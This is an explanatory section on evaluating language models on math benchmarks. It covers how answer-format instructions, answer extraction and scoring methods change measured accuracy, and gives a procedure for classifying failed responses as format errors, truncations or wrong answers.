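*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) gives a better idea of how the loss in performance depends on how much the format demands. Fan gave four models 100 of the hardest MATH problems and varied the JSON they had to produce. The heaviest template had separate fields for the known values, the approach, each verified step and more. As a control, another prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

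With the heavy template, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, while the prose control scored 80.7%. Most of the drop was due to truncation, since 49% of the JSON responses hit the limit of 2,048 tokens and accuracy rose to 84.0% with a limit of 8,192. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without any truncation, and a higher limit did not help. All its JSON was readable, so an evaluator who counted only format errors would have missed the 28-point loss.

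A light template, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, did not clearly lower either model's score. A template with only an answer field lowered GPT-4o's score from 56.3% to 17.0%, because it left no room for working through the problem.

Fan also questions whether strong closed models are unaffected by format. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, in free form and 91.0% in JSON. The gap is seven problems, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first lost no accuracy under the heavy template, scoring 93% in one batch, but later reruns of that condition gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the developer's service, since the other conditions stayed stable. Whatever the cause, the reruns weaken the claim that strong models can follow a heavy template without losing accuracy.

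The most serious risk of an ordinary answer instruction is that it may stop the model from writing out any reasoning. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), an instruction to put the answer inside tags made small trained models write two bare lines with no reasoning. Their accuracy was between 46.3% and 77.8%, compared with 88.9% to 98.6% when a more natural prompt let them reason. Ariel and colleagues tried four wordings of a single sentence asking for a final answer without reasoning, and some models still reasoned under some of them. In every model whose share of long answers varied much between the wordings, accuracy rose with that share.

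### The Qwen3 experiment

Sang and colleagues ran their experiment because they could not reproduce Qwen's published results. They were using prompts from DAPO-Math-17k, a set of training problems that asks for the answer on a last line beginning "Answer:". Their MATH-500 scores came out between 20 and more than 40 points too low. They suspected the format, so they tested four sizes of Qwen3, with thinking off, on MATH-500 and the 30-problem AIME sets from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every problem 16 times under each of three instructions:

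- **Box:** "Let's think step by step and output the final answer within `\boxed{}`."
- **Answer line:** "The last line of your response should be of the form Answer: `$Answer`", with a request to solve the problem step by step and a reminder to put the answer on its own line.
- **None:** the problem alone.

The scorer changed with the instruction. When the instruction asked for a boxed answer, or when there was no instruction, the scorer took the answer from the box and accepted some equivalent forms. When the instruction asked for an answer line, it searched for "Answer:" and required an exact character match with the answer key. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

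| Model | Instruction | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Box | 81.0 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| | None | 78.9 | 23.3 | 20.2 |
| | Answer line | 39.1 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Box | 80.5 | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| | None | 78.7 | 28.5 | 20.2 |
| | Answer line | 60.4 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Box | 83.3 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| | None | 82.3 | 29.8 | 27.5 |
| | Answer line | 52.9 | 17.3 | 6.5 |
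| Qwen3-32B | Box | 82.4 | 26.0 | 20.8 |
| | None | 80.8 | 29.4 | 23.1 |
| | Answer line | 52.8 | 17.5 | 5.6 |

Asking for a boxed answer and giving no instruction produced similar results. On AIME, leaving out the instruction sometimes raised the score by 3 or 4 points, only about one problem in 30. Asking for an answer line gave far lower scores for every model, with drops of 20 to 42 points on MATH-500. Even with the box, MATH-500 scores were 4 to 7 points below the published ones, a gap that Sang and colleagues attribute to sampling and other differences in the set-up.

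They then looked for correct answers that the scorer had missed because the model put them in a box. Subtracting these from the total loss leaves the part that the missed answers do not explain. The total loss here is the gap between the box and answer-line conditions over all 560 problems, with each benchmark weighted by its number of problems.

| Model | Total loss (points) | Correct answer in a box, missed | Remainder |
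|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.1 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.6 | 3.9 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.7 | 2.7 | 25.0 |

The missed boxes are format errors, and they become rarer as the models get larger. Sang and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt better to an unfamiliar instruction. They read the remainder as a sign that the instruction also made the reasoning worse, but acknowledge that their comparison cannot isolate this effect.

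The instruction and the scorer changed together, so the remainder mixes correct answers the scorer missed with any real decline in reasoning. Suppose a model solves the coin problem and writes "Answer: 0.375" on its last line, as instructed. The answer-line scorer gives it zero, just as the textbook scorer did with the boxed 0.375. The search for missed answers looked only in boxes, so this response would stay in the remainder, although its reasoning was sound and it broke no rule.

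Two comparisons suggest that scorer misses make up much of the remainder. First, the remainder is largest for the two largest models, which left the fewest correct answers in boxes. If following the format distracted a model from the mathematics, the larger models should have coped better. Second, Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on MATH-500 with thinking off and had a judge model compare the answers. Asking for a whole document in one of four formats lowered its score by between 4.0 and 6.8 points on average. Asking for one closing line is unlikely to lower it several times as much.

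The AIME results suggest the opposite. AIME answers are whole numbers, which vary less in notation, yet Qwen3-32B's score fell from 20.8% to 5.6% on the 2025 set. The instruction may have harmed the reasoning, or the extractor may have failed because of something else on the last line, such as bold type around the word "Answer".

Scoring both sets of saved responses with the same tolerant scorer would settle most of this, because any remaining difference would have to come from the responses themselves. Verma showed with three extractors that the scorer alone can produce gaps this large.

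### Wording the instruction

For mathematics, a boxed answer is the sensible default because many models already use that format. The evaluator could let models that have learned another format use their own, but then the models no longer answer the same prompt. When comparing models, it is better to keep one instruction and report how often each model followed it.

The instruction should ask for the working first and the answer last. It should avoid words such as "only" or "just the answer" unless the evaluator wants to test answers without working. Models don't always follow such wording. When Ariel and colleagues told models not to show working "under any circumstances", the models still answered at length a third of the time.

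A sample answer shows the model exactly what to write. The prompt in *QuickScope* does this in two short sentences: "Provide your final answer inside `\boxed{}`. For example, respond with `\boxed{42}`." If the scorer accepts only one notation, the instruction has to name it. For the coin problem it could read:

> Work through the problem step by step. Then give your final answer as a simplified fraction inside `\boxed{}`, for example `\boxed{5/7}`.

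With this wording, a boxed 0.375 is a format error, whereas under the original instruction it was a scorer miss. The model now has a fair chance to avoid a score of zero. But each added rule is another one the model can break, so it is usually better to leave the rule out and make the scorer accept both forms.

The MathIF results are a reason to put the instruction after the problem, closer to where the answer will be, though Fu and colleagues did not test that placement on its own. The results don't justify interrupting the model's reasoning with a reminder, because doing so led to many fewer correct answers.

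If the final output must be a large JSON file, the evaluator can let the model solve the problem freely and ask for the file in a second call. This is only appropriate if the real system will also make two calls. Otherwise, the test would hide a problem that users will face.

### Piloting it on every model

No general rule predicts which models will behave like MiniMax-M3, so the evaluator should try the instruction on every model before the main run. About 50 problems from outside the test set are enough to find a serious failure. The pilot should use the same token limit and thinking mode as the real evaluation, since both affect whether the model gives an answer at all. Someone should then read every response in which the extractor found no answer, along with a sample of those marked wrong, because a reader can easily spot a wrong key name or a bold "Answer:" that an accuracy figure doesn't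 reveal.

A small pilot measures compliance better than it measures accuracy. If all 50 responses comply, the true failure rate is probably below about 6%. Ariel and colleagues similarly found that, on mathematics problems, each model's share of long answers in 50 questions almost perfectly predicted its share in the full run. Testing whether the wording changes the reasoning takes many more problems. The seven-problem gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was inconclusive even with 133 problems.

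To test for that effect, the evaluator should give the model the same problems under two wordings, for example with the box and with no format request, and score both sets of answers with the same tolerant scorer. The effect can occur even when the model always follows the format. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), a model gave its answer in the required tags every time under two prompts, one of which also asked for its reasoning. It declined to answer 3.3% of the questions when asked for its reasoning and 25.4% when not. Only 24 of 122 questions got the same final answer under these two prompts and a third with no tags.

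If a model fails the pilot, the evaluator can reword the instruction but should then rerun the pilot on all the models, because a wording that helps one may hurt another. The evaluator should settle the wording, like the scoring rule, before seeing any test scores, and then publish it word for word. Ariel and colleagues ranked models by how much each gained from written reasoning on GSM8K, and found that rewording one sentence reversed the order of 13% of model pairs.

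## Finding the answer in the text and comparing it with the key

The choice of scorer can change a model's accuracy by almost 80 percentage points, even with the same prompt and the same saved responses. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Zhou, 2026), a follow-up to the Qwen3 experiment, Qwen3-8B answered each MATH-500 problem eight times, this time with thinking mode on. The prompt again asked for a last line beginning "Answer:". Zhou marked the 4,000 responses with three scorers. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

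| Scorer | Extraction | Comparison | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters | Exact match after clean-up | 18.55 | 35.05 |
| B | As A, but looks for a box if there is no "Answer:" | Exact match after clean-up | 78.15 | 71.73 |
| C | Math-Verify searches the whole response | Symbolic algebra | 96.35 | 94.53 |

For Qwen3-8B, the 59.60-point gap between A and B comes from extraction, the only step where they differ. The model had learned to box its final answer and often left out the line that the prompt asked for. Zhou attributes the other gap, 18.20 points between B and C, to comparison. In those cases, B extracted an answer equal to the key but failed to match the two.

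This split is approximate. C also extracts answers somewhat differently from B, so extraction may account for a few of the 18.20 points. The split also depends on the order of the changes. If Zhou had added symbolic algebra to A first, the gain would have been smaller, because algebra can only help with answers that the extractor has found. The AIME results still support the attribution, because the step from B to C added only 1.25 to 3.33 points when the answers were whole numbers.

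A scorer produces a *false negative* when it marks a correct answer wrong, and a *false positive* when it marks a wrong or missing answer right. A change that removes false negatives may add false positives, so a higher model score does not prove that the scorer has improved. Some researchers also use "false positive" for a correct final answer reached through flawed reasoning, as in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). A scorer that checks only the final answer cannot detect those cases.

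### Extracting the answer

Suppose a response to the coin problem ends like this:

> Three of the eight sequences have exactly two heads, so the answer is 3/8. As a check, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads add up to 1.

Four common types of extractor would treat it differently.

| Extractor | What it returns |
|---|---|
| One required pattern, the box | Nothing |
| The box, or failing that the words "answer is" | 3/8 |
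| The last number in the text | 1 |
| A model that reads the whole response | 3/8, unless it misreads |

An extractor that looks for one required pattern, such as a boxed answer, rarely returns the wrong text, because models seldom box anything else. Its usual mistake is to return nothing, which can change how models rank. Jo and colleagues tried several extraction rules on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With a strict pattern, Qwen3-8B scored higher than the 14B and 32B versions. When they widened the pattern to include wordings such as "X is the answer", Qwen3-14B came first and Qwen3-8B fell to last of the three.

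Scorer B and the textbook scorer both use an ordered list of fallbacks. The order decides which answer counts when a response contains two, so B would use the "Answer:" line even if the box held a different number. Looser patterns recover more answers but also pick up more of the wrong text. Jo and colleagues point out that rules that search for the word "correct" can fail on questions asking which option is *not* correct, since the working may describe the other options as correct.

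**The last-number rule** takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it returns something whenever the response contains a digit, even if the model hasn't given an answer. It did best of the three extractors in Verma's test, but Verma warns that it may not do best on other responses.

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, measured how much riskier such loose rules are, using a benchmark of mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance examination. They compared rule-based scoring with the verdicts of a judge model, GPT-5, on problems with whole-number answers. When the response contained a box or was just the answer, the two methods disagreed on 20 of 44,982 responses (0.04%). When the rules had to take a number from an answer-like phrase or the final line, they disagreed on 463 of 25,449 (1.8%), usually because the rule had picked up an intermediate quantity from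 a long derivation.

A model that reads the whole response to extract the answer can cope with unusual wording and follow corrections, though not perfectly. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, includes a check of 100 such extractions. GPT-4o flagged five as possibly unfaithful to the response. A human reviewer then read those five and ten others, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. In the clear error, the evaluated model had revised part of its answer and the extractor had kept the old version. The resulting accuracy of 98–99% holds only if GPT-4o missed nothing in the 85 extractions the reviewer did not read.

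The instructions to the extracting model also matter. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) used the small model Qwen3-0.6B to read the output of base models and told it to return only the first final answer, ignoring any other questions and answers in the text. That makes sense for base models, which may keep writing after they answer, but it would be a poor rule for a reasoning model that corrects itself. They also withheld the question to avoid bias. An extractor that sees the question might solve the problem itself.

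Jo and colleagues had the tested model extract its own answer. They gave it the question and its earlier output, followed by "Answer:", and had it state its answer again. On MMLU this raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 87.1%, from 82.1% with the best rule. They also hand-labelled 300 cases from three models where the two methods disagreed, and the restated answer matched the human label far more often.

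### Comparing it with the key

The simplest method of comparison is a *string match after clean-up*. Scorers A and B first remove differences that don't affect the meaning, such as dollar signs and LaTeX sizing commands, and then require identical characters. A fixed list of clean-up rules cannot cover every way of writing the same quantity. Zhou gives these examples, all of which B rejected and C accepted:

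| Answer key | Model's boxed answer |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 |
| √8 | 2√2 |
| (x − 1)² | x² − 2x + 1 |

*Symbolic algebra* handles such cases by converting both answers into mathematical expressions and testing whether they are equal, for instance by checking that their difference simplifies to zero. It fails if the software cannot parse one of the answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can give wrong results for non-standard formatting and for problems with several answers. Munjal and colleagues found that it rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the key was `\frac{1}{4}`, although the two commands differ only in the size of the printed fraction. Zhou's scorer C accepted a similar fraction. Math-Verify relies on marks such as the box around an answer to recognize LaTeX, which may explain the difference, since Zhou gave the tool whole responses and Munjal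 and colleagues gave it answers already extracted from the box.

The tool's settings also matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics scorers. All the test answers were mathematically identical to the key, but the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found that one chain of checks wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more.

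Symbolic algebra can also accept wrong answers when the question requires a particular form. If a problem asks the model to factor x² − 2x + 1, a tool that treats this expression as equal to (x − 1)² will mark the model correct even if it only repeats the original expression.

The symbolic tool can also give lower scores. Munjal and colleagues graded MATH-500 answers with both Math-Verify and a standard rule-based grader, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts passed. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 95.2% with the standard grader and 89.4% with Math-Verify. The choice of grader also changed the gap between models. The base version of Qwen3-14B was 10.8 points ahead of the instruct version under the standard grader, but only 0.8 points ahead under Math-Verify.

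A *judge model* receives the question, the key, and either the extracted answer or the full response, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. It can use context that rule-based scorers can't. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as a pair that rule-based scorers struggle to match.

Judge models also make mistakes, many of them in arithmetic. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) analysed about 63,000 cases on which judges had given conflicting verdicts and found that miscalculation was the largest category of error. They then trained a judge with only 4 billion parameters to run Python code when it needed to calculate. It was right on 91.9% of a set of difficult cases, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's o3 without the tool.

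Some judges also strongly favour one verdict. Jo and colleagues had several models mark Qwen3-32B's answers to trivia questions. Qwen3-32B itself accepted 3.1% of them, while a small DeepSeek model accepted 93.9%. String matching, which compared Qwen3-32B's restated answers with a long list of acceptable ones, accepted 55.3%.

A judge that sees the full response also needs a rule for responses with correct working but a wrong final answer, because it might otherwise give credit for the working. Human labellers for *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) marked such responses wrong.

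### When following the instruction costs marks

Scorer C gave the original Qwen3 models the highest scores, but it penalized a later version for doing what the prompt asked. Zhou was working on CRISP, which trains a model to reason more briefly. One copy of the model is instructed to be concise, and a second copy learns to imitate it without that instruction. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B's average response on MATH-500 had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens to about 2,050.

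Training also led the model to use less LaTeX and to end many responses with the requested "Answer:" line and no box. Zhou applied the same three scorers before and after training.

| Model | Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| | Trained for brevity | 84.97 | 85.70 | 93.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| | Trained for brevity | 84.17 | 84.55 | 91.00 |

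Qwen3-8B's score rose by 66 points under scorer A but fell by 3 under scorer C. Part of the drop under C came from extraction, because Math-Verify's default settings extract only numbers and simple arithmetic outside a box or other LaTeX markup. If the answer to a problem is a name, such as Evelyn, a last line reading "Answer: Evelyn" follows the prompt exactly but scores 0. The original model would have ignored the instruction, boxed the name and scored 1.

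Zhou therefore added a fourth scorer, D. It runs C, then makes a second pass that puts whatever follows "Answer:" in a box and gives it to Math-Verify. The response earns credit if either pass finds a correct answer. D recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses from the trained Qwen3-8B, or 3.23 points, raising its accuracy to about 96.2%, and 219 from the trained Qwen3-14B, raising its accuracy to about 96.5%. The original models gained at most 0.73 points. Under D, the smaller model's apparent loss almost disappears, and the larger model's loss of 3.5 points becomes a gain of at least 1.2.

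### Credit for an answer the model did not give

Scorer D removes one unfairness but can introduce another. Suppose a response to the coin problem contains `\boxed{1/2}` and ends with "Answer: 3/8". D gives credit because one of the two answers is right, and would do the same if they were swapped. A model could therefore raise its score by giving different answers in the two places. To prevent this, the evaluator can set which place takes priority or count conflicting final answers as wrong.

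Looser extraction rules carry a similar risk. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* Their benchmark tests 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding and sorting numbers. The prompt asks for the answer in a box, and the parser has three fallbacks for responses without one. They checked 500 responses by hand.

| Where the parser found the answer | Share of responses (%) | False positives (%) |
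|---|---|---|
| In a box | 68.4 | 0.3 |
| After a phrase such as "The answer is" | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| In a code block | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| In the last lines | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Overall | 100 | 0.9 |

Here a false positive means that the parser extracted an incorrect answer. The increase down the table is plausible, but the rate for the last lines is based on only about 21 responses, or roughly two mistakes. The overall success rate of 98.7% that Srivastava and colleagues report for the parser is harder to accept, because the rates for the four methods range from 72.1% to 94.2%, and an average cannot exceed the highest value. Weighting the four rates by their share of the responses gives about 91.6%.

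The parser also uses the true answer in some tasks. In division problems, it accepts a number only if it is close enough to the true result. As a last resort, it searches the closing lines and takes the first number that passes its checks. It could therefore skip a wrong final answer and return a correct number from a nearby line, so an extractor should never have access to the key.

Unfinished responses are another source of undeserved credit. In tests by Jo and colleagues, some models were still reasoning when the output ended, but the extraction rules often returned an answer anyway. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the best rule found an option letter in about 92% of the unfinished responses, and 26.6% of the unfinished responses scored as correct. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. For Qwen3-8B, 42.1% of the unfinished responses scored as correct. These responses made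 up 6.2% of its total and added about 2.6 points to its accuracy.

Asking the model to restate its answer can produce an answer even when its reasoning had not reached one. Jo and colleagues count this as an advantage. But if the benchmark is meant to measure what a model can solve within the token limit, the restated answer may be a guess made after the limit had passed. Evaluators can avoid this problem by extracting answers only from the text after the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and counting any response without that marker as truncated.

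Judge models can approve responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which researchers gave judges single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:" in place of answers. The average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. If the extractor returns nothing, the scorer should record that and not pass the response to a judge.

### How accurate rules and judges are

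Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based scorers, including Math-Verify, on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o provided the reference verdicts, which agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. The scorers' *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was above 99%. Their *recall*, the share of correct answers that they accepted, averaged only 86% and was 78% on the hardest dataset. Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve more complex problems, whose answers the scorers often misjudge.

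Rule-based scorers do worse outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers many subjects, a scorer based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A model trained for the task accepted 78.7%. Lists and text answers caused the most trouble. These figures measure agreement with Gemini, which may have misjudged some of the answers.

A judge that recognizes more correct answers may also accept more wrong ones. Li and colleagues compared judges with human verdicts on 3,989 responses to science and mathematics questions. In one mathematics test, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B recognized 92.0% of the correct answers, while four judges trained for marking recognized 54% to 65%. Yet the trained judges gave the right verdict more often overall, in 80% to 83% of cases compared with 78% for Qwen2.5-7B, because they were better at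 rejecting wrong answers.

False positives and false negatives affect a benchmark differently. If a model truly answers a share *p* of the problems correctly, and the scorer has a false-negative rate *n* and a false-positive rate *f*, then

measured accuracy = *p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based scorer had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a judge model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Applying these rates to two hypothetical models gives the following results, in percent.

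| Scorer | Model that is right 90% of the time | Model that is right 50% of the time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Rules | 80.6 | 44.8 | 35.8 |
| Judge | 78.8 | 58.7 | 20.1 |

The rules understate both models' scores. The judge understates the strong model's score but overstates the weak one's, which halves the gap between them. The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same for both models, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that they often aren't.

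That judge was unusually unreliable. In Park and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, GPT-5's verdicts matched those from the rules on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 cases and stricter in 132. The answers were whole numbers, which are the easiest to compare, so this result does not show how well GPT-5 would judge long formulas.

Huang and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. The rules mark every answer first, and a judge then reviews only those the rules rejected. In their tests, this raised recall by about 3 points over the rules alone and kept precision above 98%. An answer that passes the rules is almost always correct, so the judge is needed only for rejected answers, where the rules are less reliable. This also takes less compute than having a judge review every answer.

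### Telling a scorer miss from a format error

When a correct answer scores zero, the failure is a format error if the response broke a rule stated in the prompt, even if a more tolerant scorer would have given credit. Breaking a requirement that exists only in the extractor's code does not count as a format error, because the model had no access to it.

The table applies this test to Zhou's prompt, which asked for a last line beginning "Answer:". All the answers are correct, and the key for the coin problem is 3/8.

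| How the response ends | Scored zero by | Did it break a stated rule? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{3/8}`, with no "Answer:" line | A | Yes | Format error |
| `\boxed{0.375}`, with no "Answer:" line | A and B | Yes | Format error |
| "Answer: 0.375" | A and B | No | Scorer miss |
| "Answer: Evelyn", for a problem about names | C | No | Scorer miss |

The two responses with 0.375 both fail at the comparison step under scorer B but belong to different classes, so Zhou's split between extraction and comparison does not give the number of format errors. Nearly all of the 59.60 points from extraction must be format errors, since scorer A could find no "Answer:" line in those responses. The 18.20 points from comparison may or may not be format errors, depending on whether each response also contained that line.

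Evaluators need to decide in advance how to count some cases. For example, a strict pattern may miss the final answer if the label "Answer:" is in bold. This is best counted as a scorer miss, because the prompt did not mention bold type and a human reader would find the answer where the prompt asked for it.

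## Sorting failed responses into format errors, cut-off responses and wrong answers

A failed response often has more than one fault, so its label can depend on what the evaluator checks first. Suppose a response to the coin problem reads "exactly two heads" as "at least two heads", answers 1/2 and leaves out the box. An evaluator who looks for the box first will record a format error, while one who reads the working first will record a misreading. Evaluators can avoid this problem by making the same checks in the same order for every response and labelling each fault they find.

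### Seven questions in order

The procedure applies to every response that scored zero. It starts with facts that software records automatically and leaves the judgments that need a reader until last.

1. Did the request fail or time out? If so, there is no response to judge, and the evaluator should send the request again. A server error is no evidence about the model.
2. Did the response hit its token limit before giving a final answer? If so, it is a truncation. The service that runs the model normally reports why each response stopped. This check has to come before the search for an answer, because the extractor finds nothing either way.
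3. Is there a final answer? If the model finished without giving one, the response broke the answer instruction and is a format error. There is nothing to compare with the key, so the sorting stops here.
4. Is there exactly one? Two conflicting final answers are a format error and earn no credit, because otherwise a model could gain by hedging. The same answer stated twice counts as one.
5. Does the response obey the answer instruction? The evaluator should check it against the wording of the prompt, not against the extractor's code. A breach is a format error, but the sorting continues, because the answer may still be right or wrong.
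6. Does the answer match the conclusion of the model's own working? The evaluator should flag a mismatch, because a model that reached the right result and then wrote down another has a different problem from one that could not solve the task.
7. Is the answer right? If it is wrong, the response contains a substantive error. If it is right and the response broke no stated rule, the zero was a scorer miss.

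Rerunning a timed-out question, as in EverydayBench, is reasonable when a busy server caused the timeout. If the evaluator limited the time on purpose, the timeout belongs with the truncations, because running out of time is then much like running out of tokens. In both cases, every model should get the same number of reruns.

A response that reaches the token limit after giving its answer, for example while adding a second check, should not count as cut off and should go on to the later questions. It is also a mistake to accept a number from unfinished working as the answer, and Jo and colleagues found that extraction rules often return such numbers.

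A mismatch between working and answer is harder to classify. If the working ends with 3/8 but the box contains 5/8, the model has followed the instruction on how to give its answer, so this is not a format error. The mismatch resembles the encoding errors in Newman's scheme for school mathematics. The simplest treatment is to count the answer as wrong and keep the mismatch flagged. The flag can also expose a faulty extractor, because someone reading the response may find that the extractor took the wrong number. The flag does not explain why the model wrote 5/8, because the model may not have reached its answer through the working it wrote down.

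### Five responses to the coin problem

The prompt again asks for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, and the key is 3/8.

| Response | Why it stopped | Format | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The eight sequences are HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT," | Token limit | Truncation | None |
| "HHT, HTH and THH have exactly two heads." | Finished | Format error: no final answer | None |
| "`\boxed{3/8}`, or `\boxed{1/4}` if order doesn't matter." | Finished | Format error: two answers | No credit |
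| "Four of the eight sequences have at least two heads, so the answer is 1/2." | Finished | Format error: no box | Wrong |
| "HHT, HTH and THH qualify, which gives 3/8. `\boxed{5/8}`" | Finished | No error | Wrong, and contradicts the working |

The hedged response shows why the check for a single answer matters. A scorer that keeps only the last box would record 1/4 as the answer, while one that accepts any correct box would give the response full credit.

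The response that answers 1/2 without a box is both off-format and wrong. If the evaluator stopped at the missing box, the response would seem to have lost the mark because of formatting, but adding the box would not have earned it. To find out how many marks better formatting would recover, the evaluator therefore has to check the answers as well as count the format errors.

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) found this kind of double failure on a larger scale in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*. They gave models mathematics problems in nine languages besides English and, in one condition, required them to reason in the language of the problem. A response counted as correct only if the answer was right and at least 90% of the text was in the required language. On competition problems in Japanese, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B often slipped into Chinese, and only 25.3%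 of its responses met the language rule. That limited its accuracy to at most 25.3%. Its actual accuracy was 6.0%, compared with 55.0% when it read the problems in Japanese and reasoned in English.

Barua and colleagues read the responses that had switched language and found that most of their answers were also wrong. Relaxing the language rule would therefore have raised the score only a little. They could establish this only by checking the answers in responses that had already broken the rule, since the figures above might suggest that the rule had hidden many correct answers.

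### How published schemes label the same response

Most published error analyses give each failure a single label, so they need a rule for responses with several faults. The analyses differ in that rule and in what they count as a format error.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MindTopo*, use the broadest category, "instruction following", which has five sub-types. Their benchmark tests whether models that read images can reason about spatial relations, such as whether a rope is knotted or a fence has a gap. The prompts ask for exactly one JSON object containing the answer. They sorted 910 failures, 35 from each of two models on each of 13 tasks, into seven categories, including "instruction following".

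| Sub-type of instruction-following error | Example | Label under the seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid answer format | Prose where the prompt asks for JSON | Format error |
| Several answers, a hedged answer or none | "A or C" on a multiple-choice question | Format error |
| Broken output rule | Extra fields that the scorer cannot handle | Format error |
| Working and answer disagree | The working finds three holes and the answer is 4 | Wrong answer, with a flag |
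| Truncation | A long list of rope ends that breaks off mid-sentence | Truncation |

Ge and colleagues check their categories in a fixed order and assign the first one that explains the failure. They check instruction following first, before misunderstanding the task and misreading the image. The off-format answer of 1/2 breaks an explicit output rule, so it would go under instruction following, and the label would not record the misreading.

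Yari and Koto would label it differently. They divide each wrong solution into numbered steps and label the first step at which the reasoning can no longer lead to a valid solution. Their "format error" covers an answer presented incorrectly after correct reasoning, and any other breach of the required format. In the response that answers 1/2, the misreading comes before the missing box, so they would label it "prompt misinterpretation". Because a missing box usually comes at the end of a response, it rarely determines the label unless everything before it was sound.

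Barua and colleagues classified each wrong response by the mistake that did most to make the answer wrong. Their closest category is "output generation", which includes both a missing box and text that repeats endlessly. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to label up to 100 wrong responses for each language and condition. For the response that answers 1/2, the label would probably have been "problem comprehension", since boxing the answer would not have made it right. A rule based on the most important mistake leaves more to the labeller's judgement than a fixed order does.

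*LLMEval-Fair*, a benchmark of university examination questions in Chinese, reverses the order used in *MindTopo*, putting gaps in knowledge first, then misunderstanding, faulty logic, factual errors and finally format. It also applies the format label only to answers that are correct in substance. The response that answers 1/2 would count as a misunderstanding, like the scheme's example of a model that overlooks the word "first" in a question.

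The table compares the labels for this response with those for the response that stopped at its token limit. The labels are inferred from the published definitions.

| Scheme | How it chooses one label | Off-format and wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | First category that applies, with format first | Instruction following | Instruction following |
| Yari and Koto | First erroneous step | Prompt misinterpretation | Unclear |
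| Barua and colleagues | Most critical mistake | Problem comprehension, probably | Output generation, probably |
| *LLMEval-Fair* | First category that applies, with format last | Misunderstanding | No category fits |

These differences make published shares of format errors hard to compare. Ge and colleagues classed 189 of 560 failures on reasoning tasks (33.8%) as instruction-following failures, including responses that would have been wrong in any format. In *LLMEval-Fair*, gaps in knowledge and misunderstandings account for 87.5% of errors, which leaves at most 12.5% for format, logic and factual errors combined. The two studies also used different models and questions, but their shares would not be comparable even if both schemes had sorted the same responses.

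A single label is still useful for a chart whose shares must add up to 100%. The evaluator can record both faults and derive a single label from them with a published rule. An evaluator who records only "instruction following" can't later tell from that label whether the answer was right.

### Whether truncation is a format error

Truncation arguably counts as a format error, because the prompt asked for a final answer and the response does not contain one, so the user cannot use it. The model also causes some truncation, for example by repeating itself until the tokens run out.

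The case for treating truncated responses as a separate class is that the prompt usually doesn't include the length limit, so the model can't knowingly follow it. The evaluator can also change the number of truncations by changing one setting. And we can't tell whether a truncated response would have followed the answer instruction, since the model might have boxed its answer correctly a few lines later. These seem the better reasons, so the procedure counts truncations separately.

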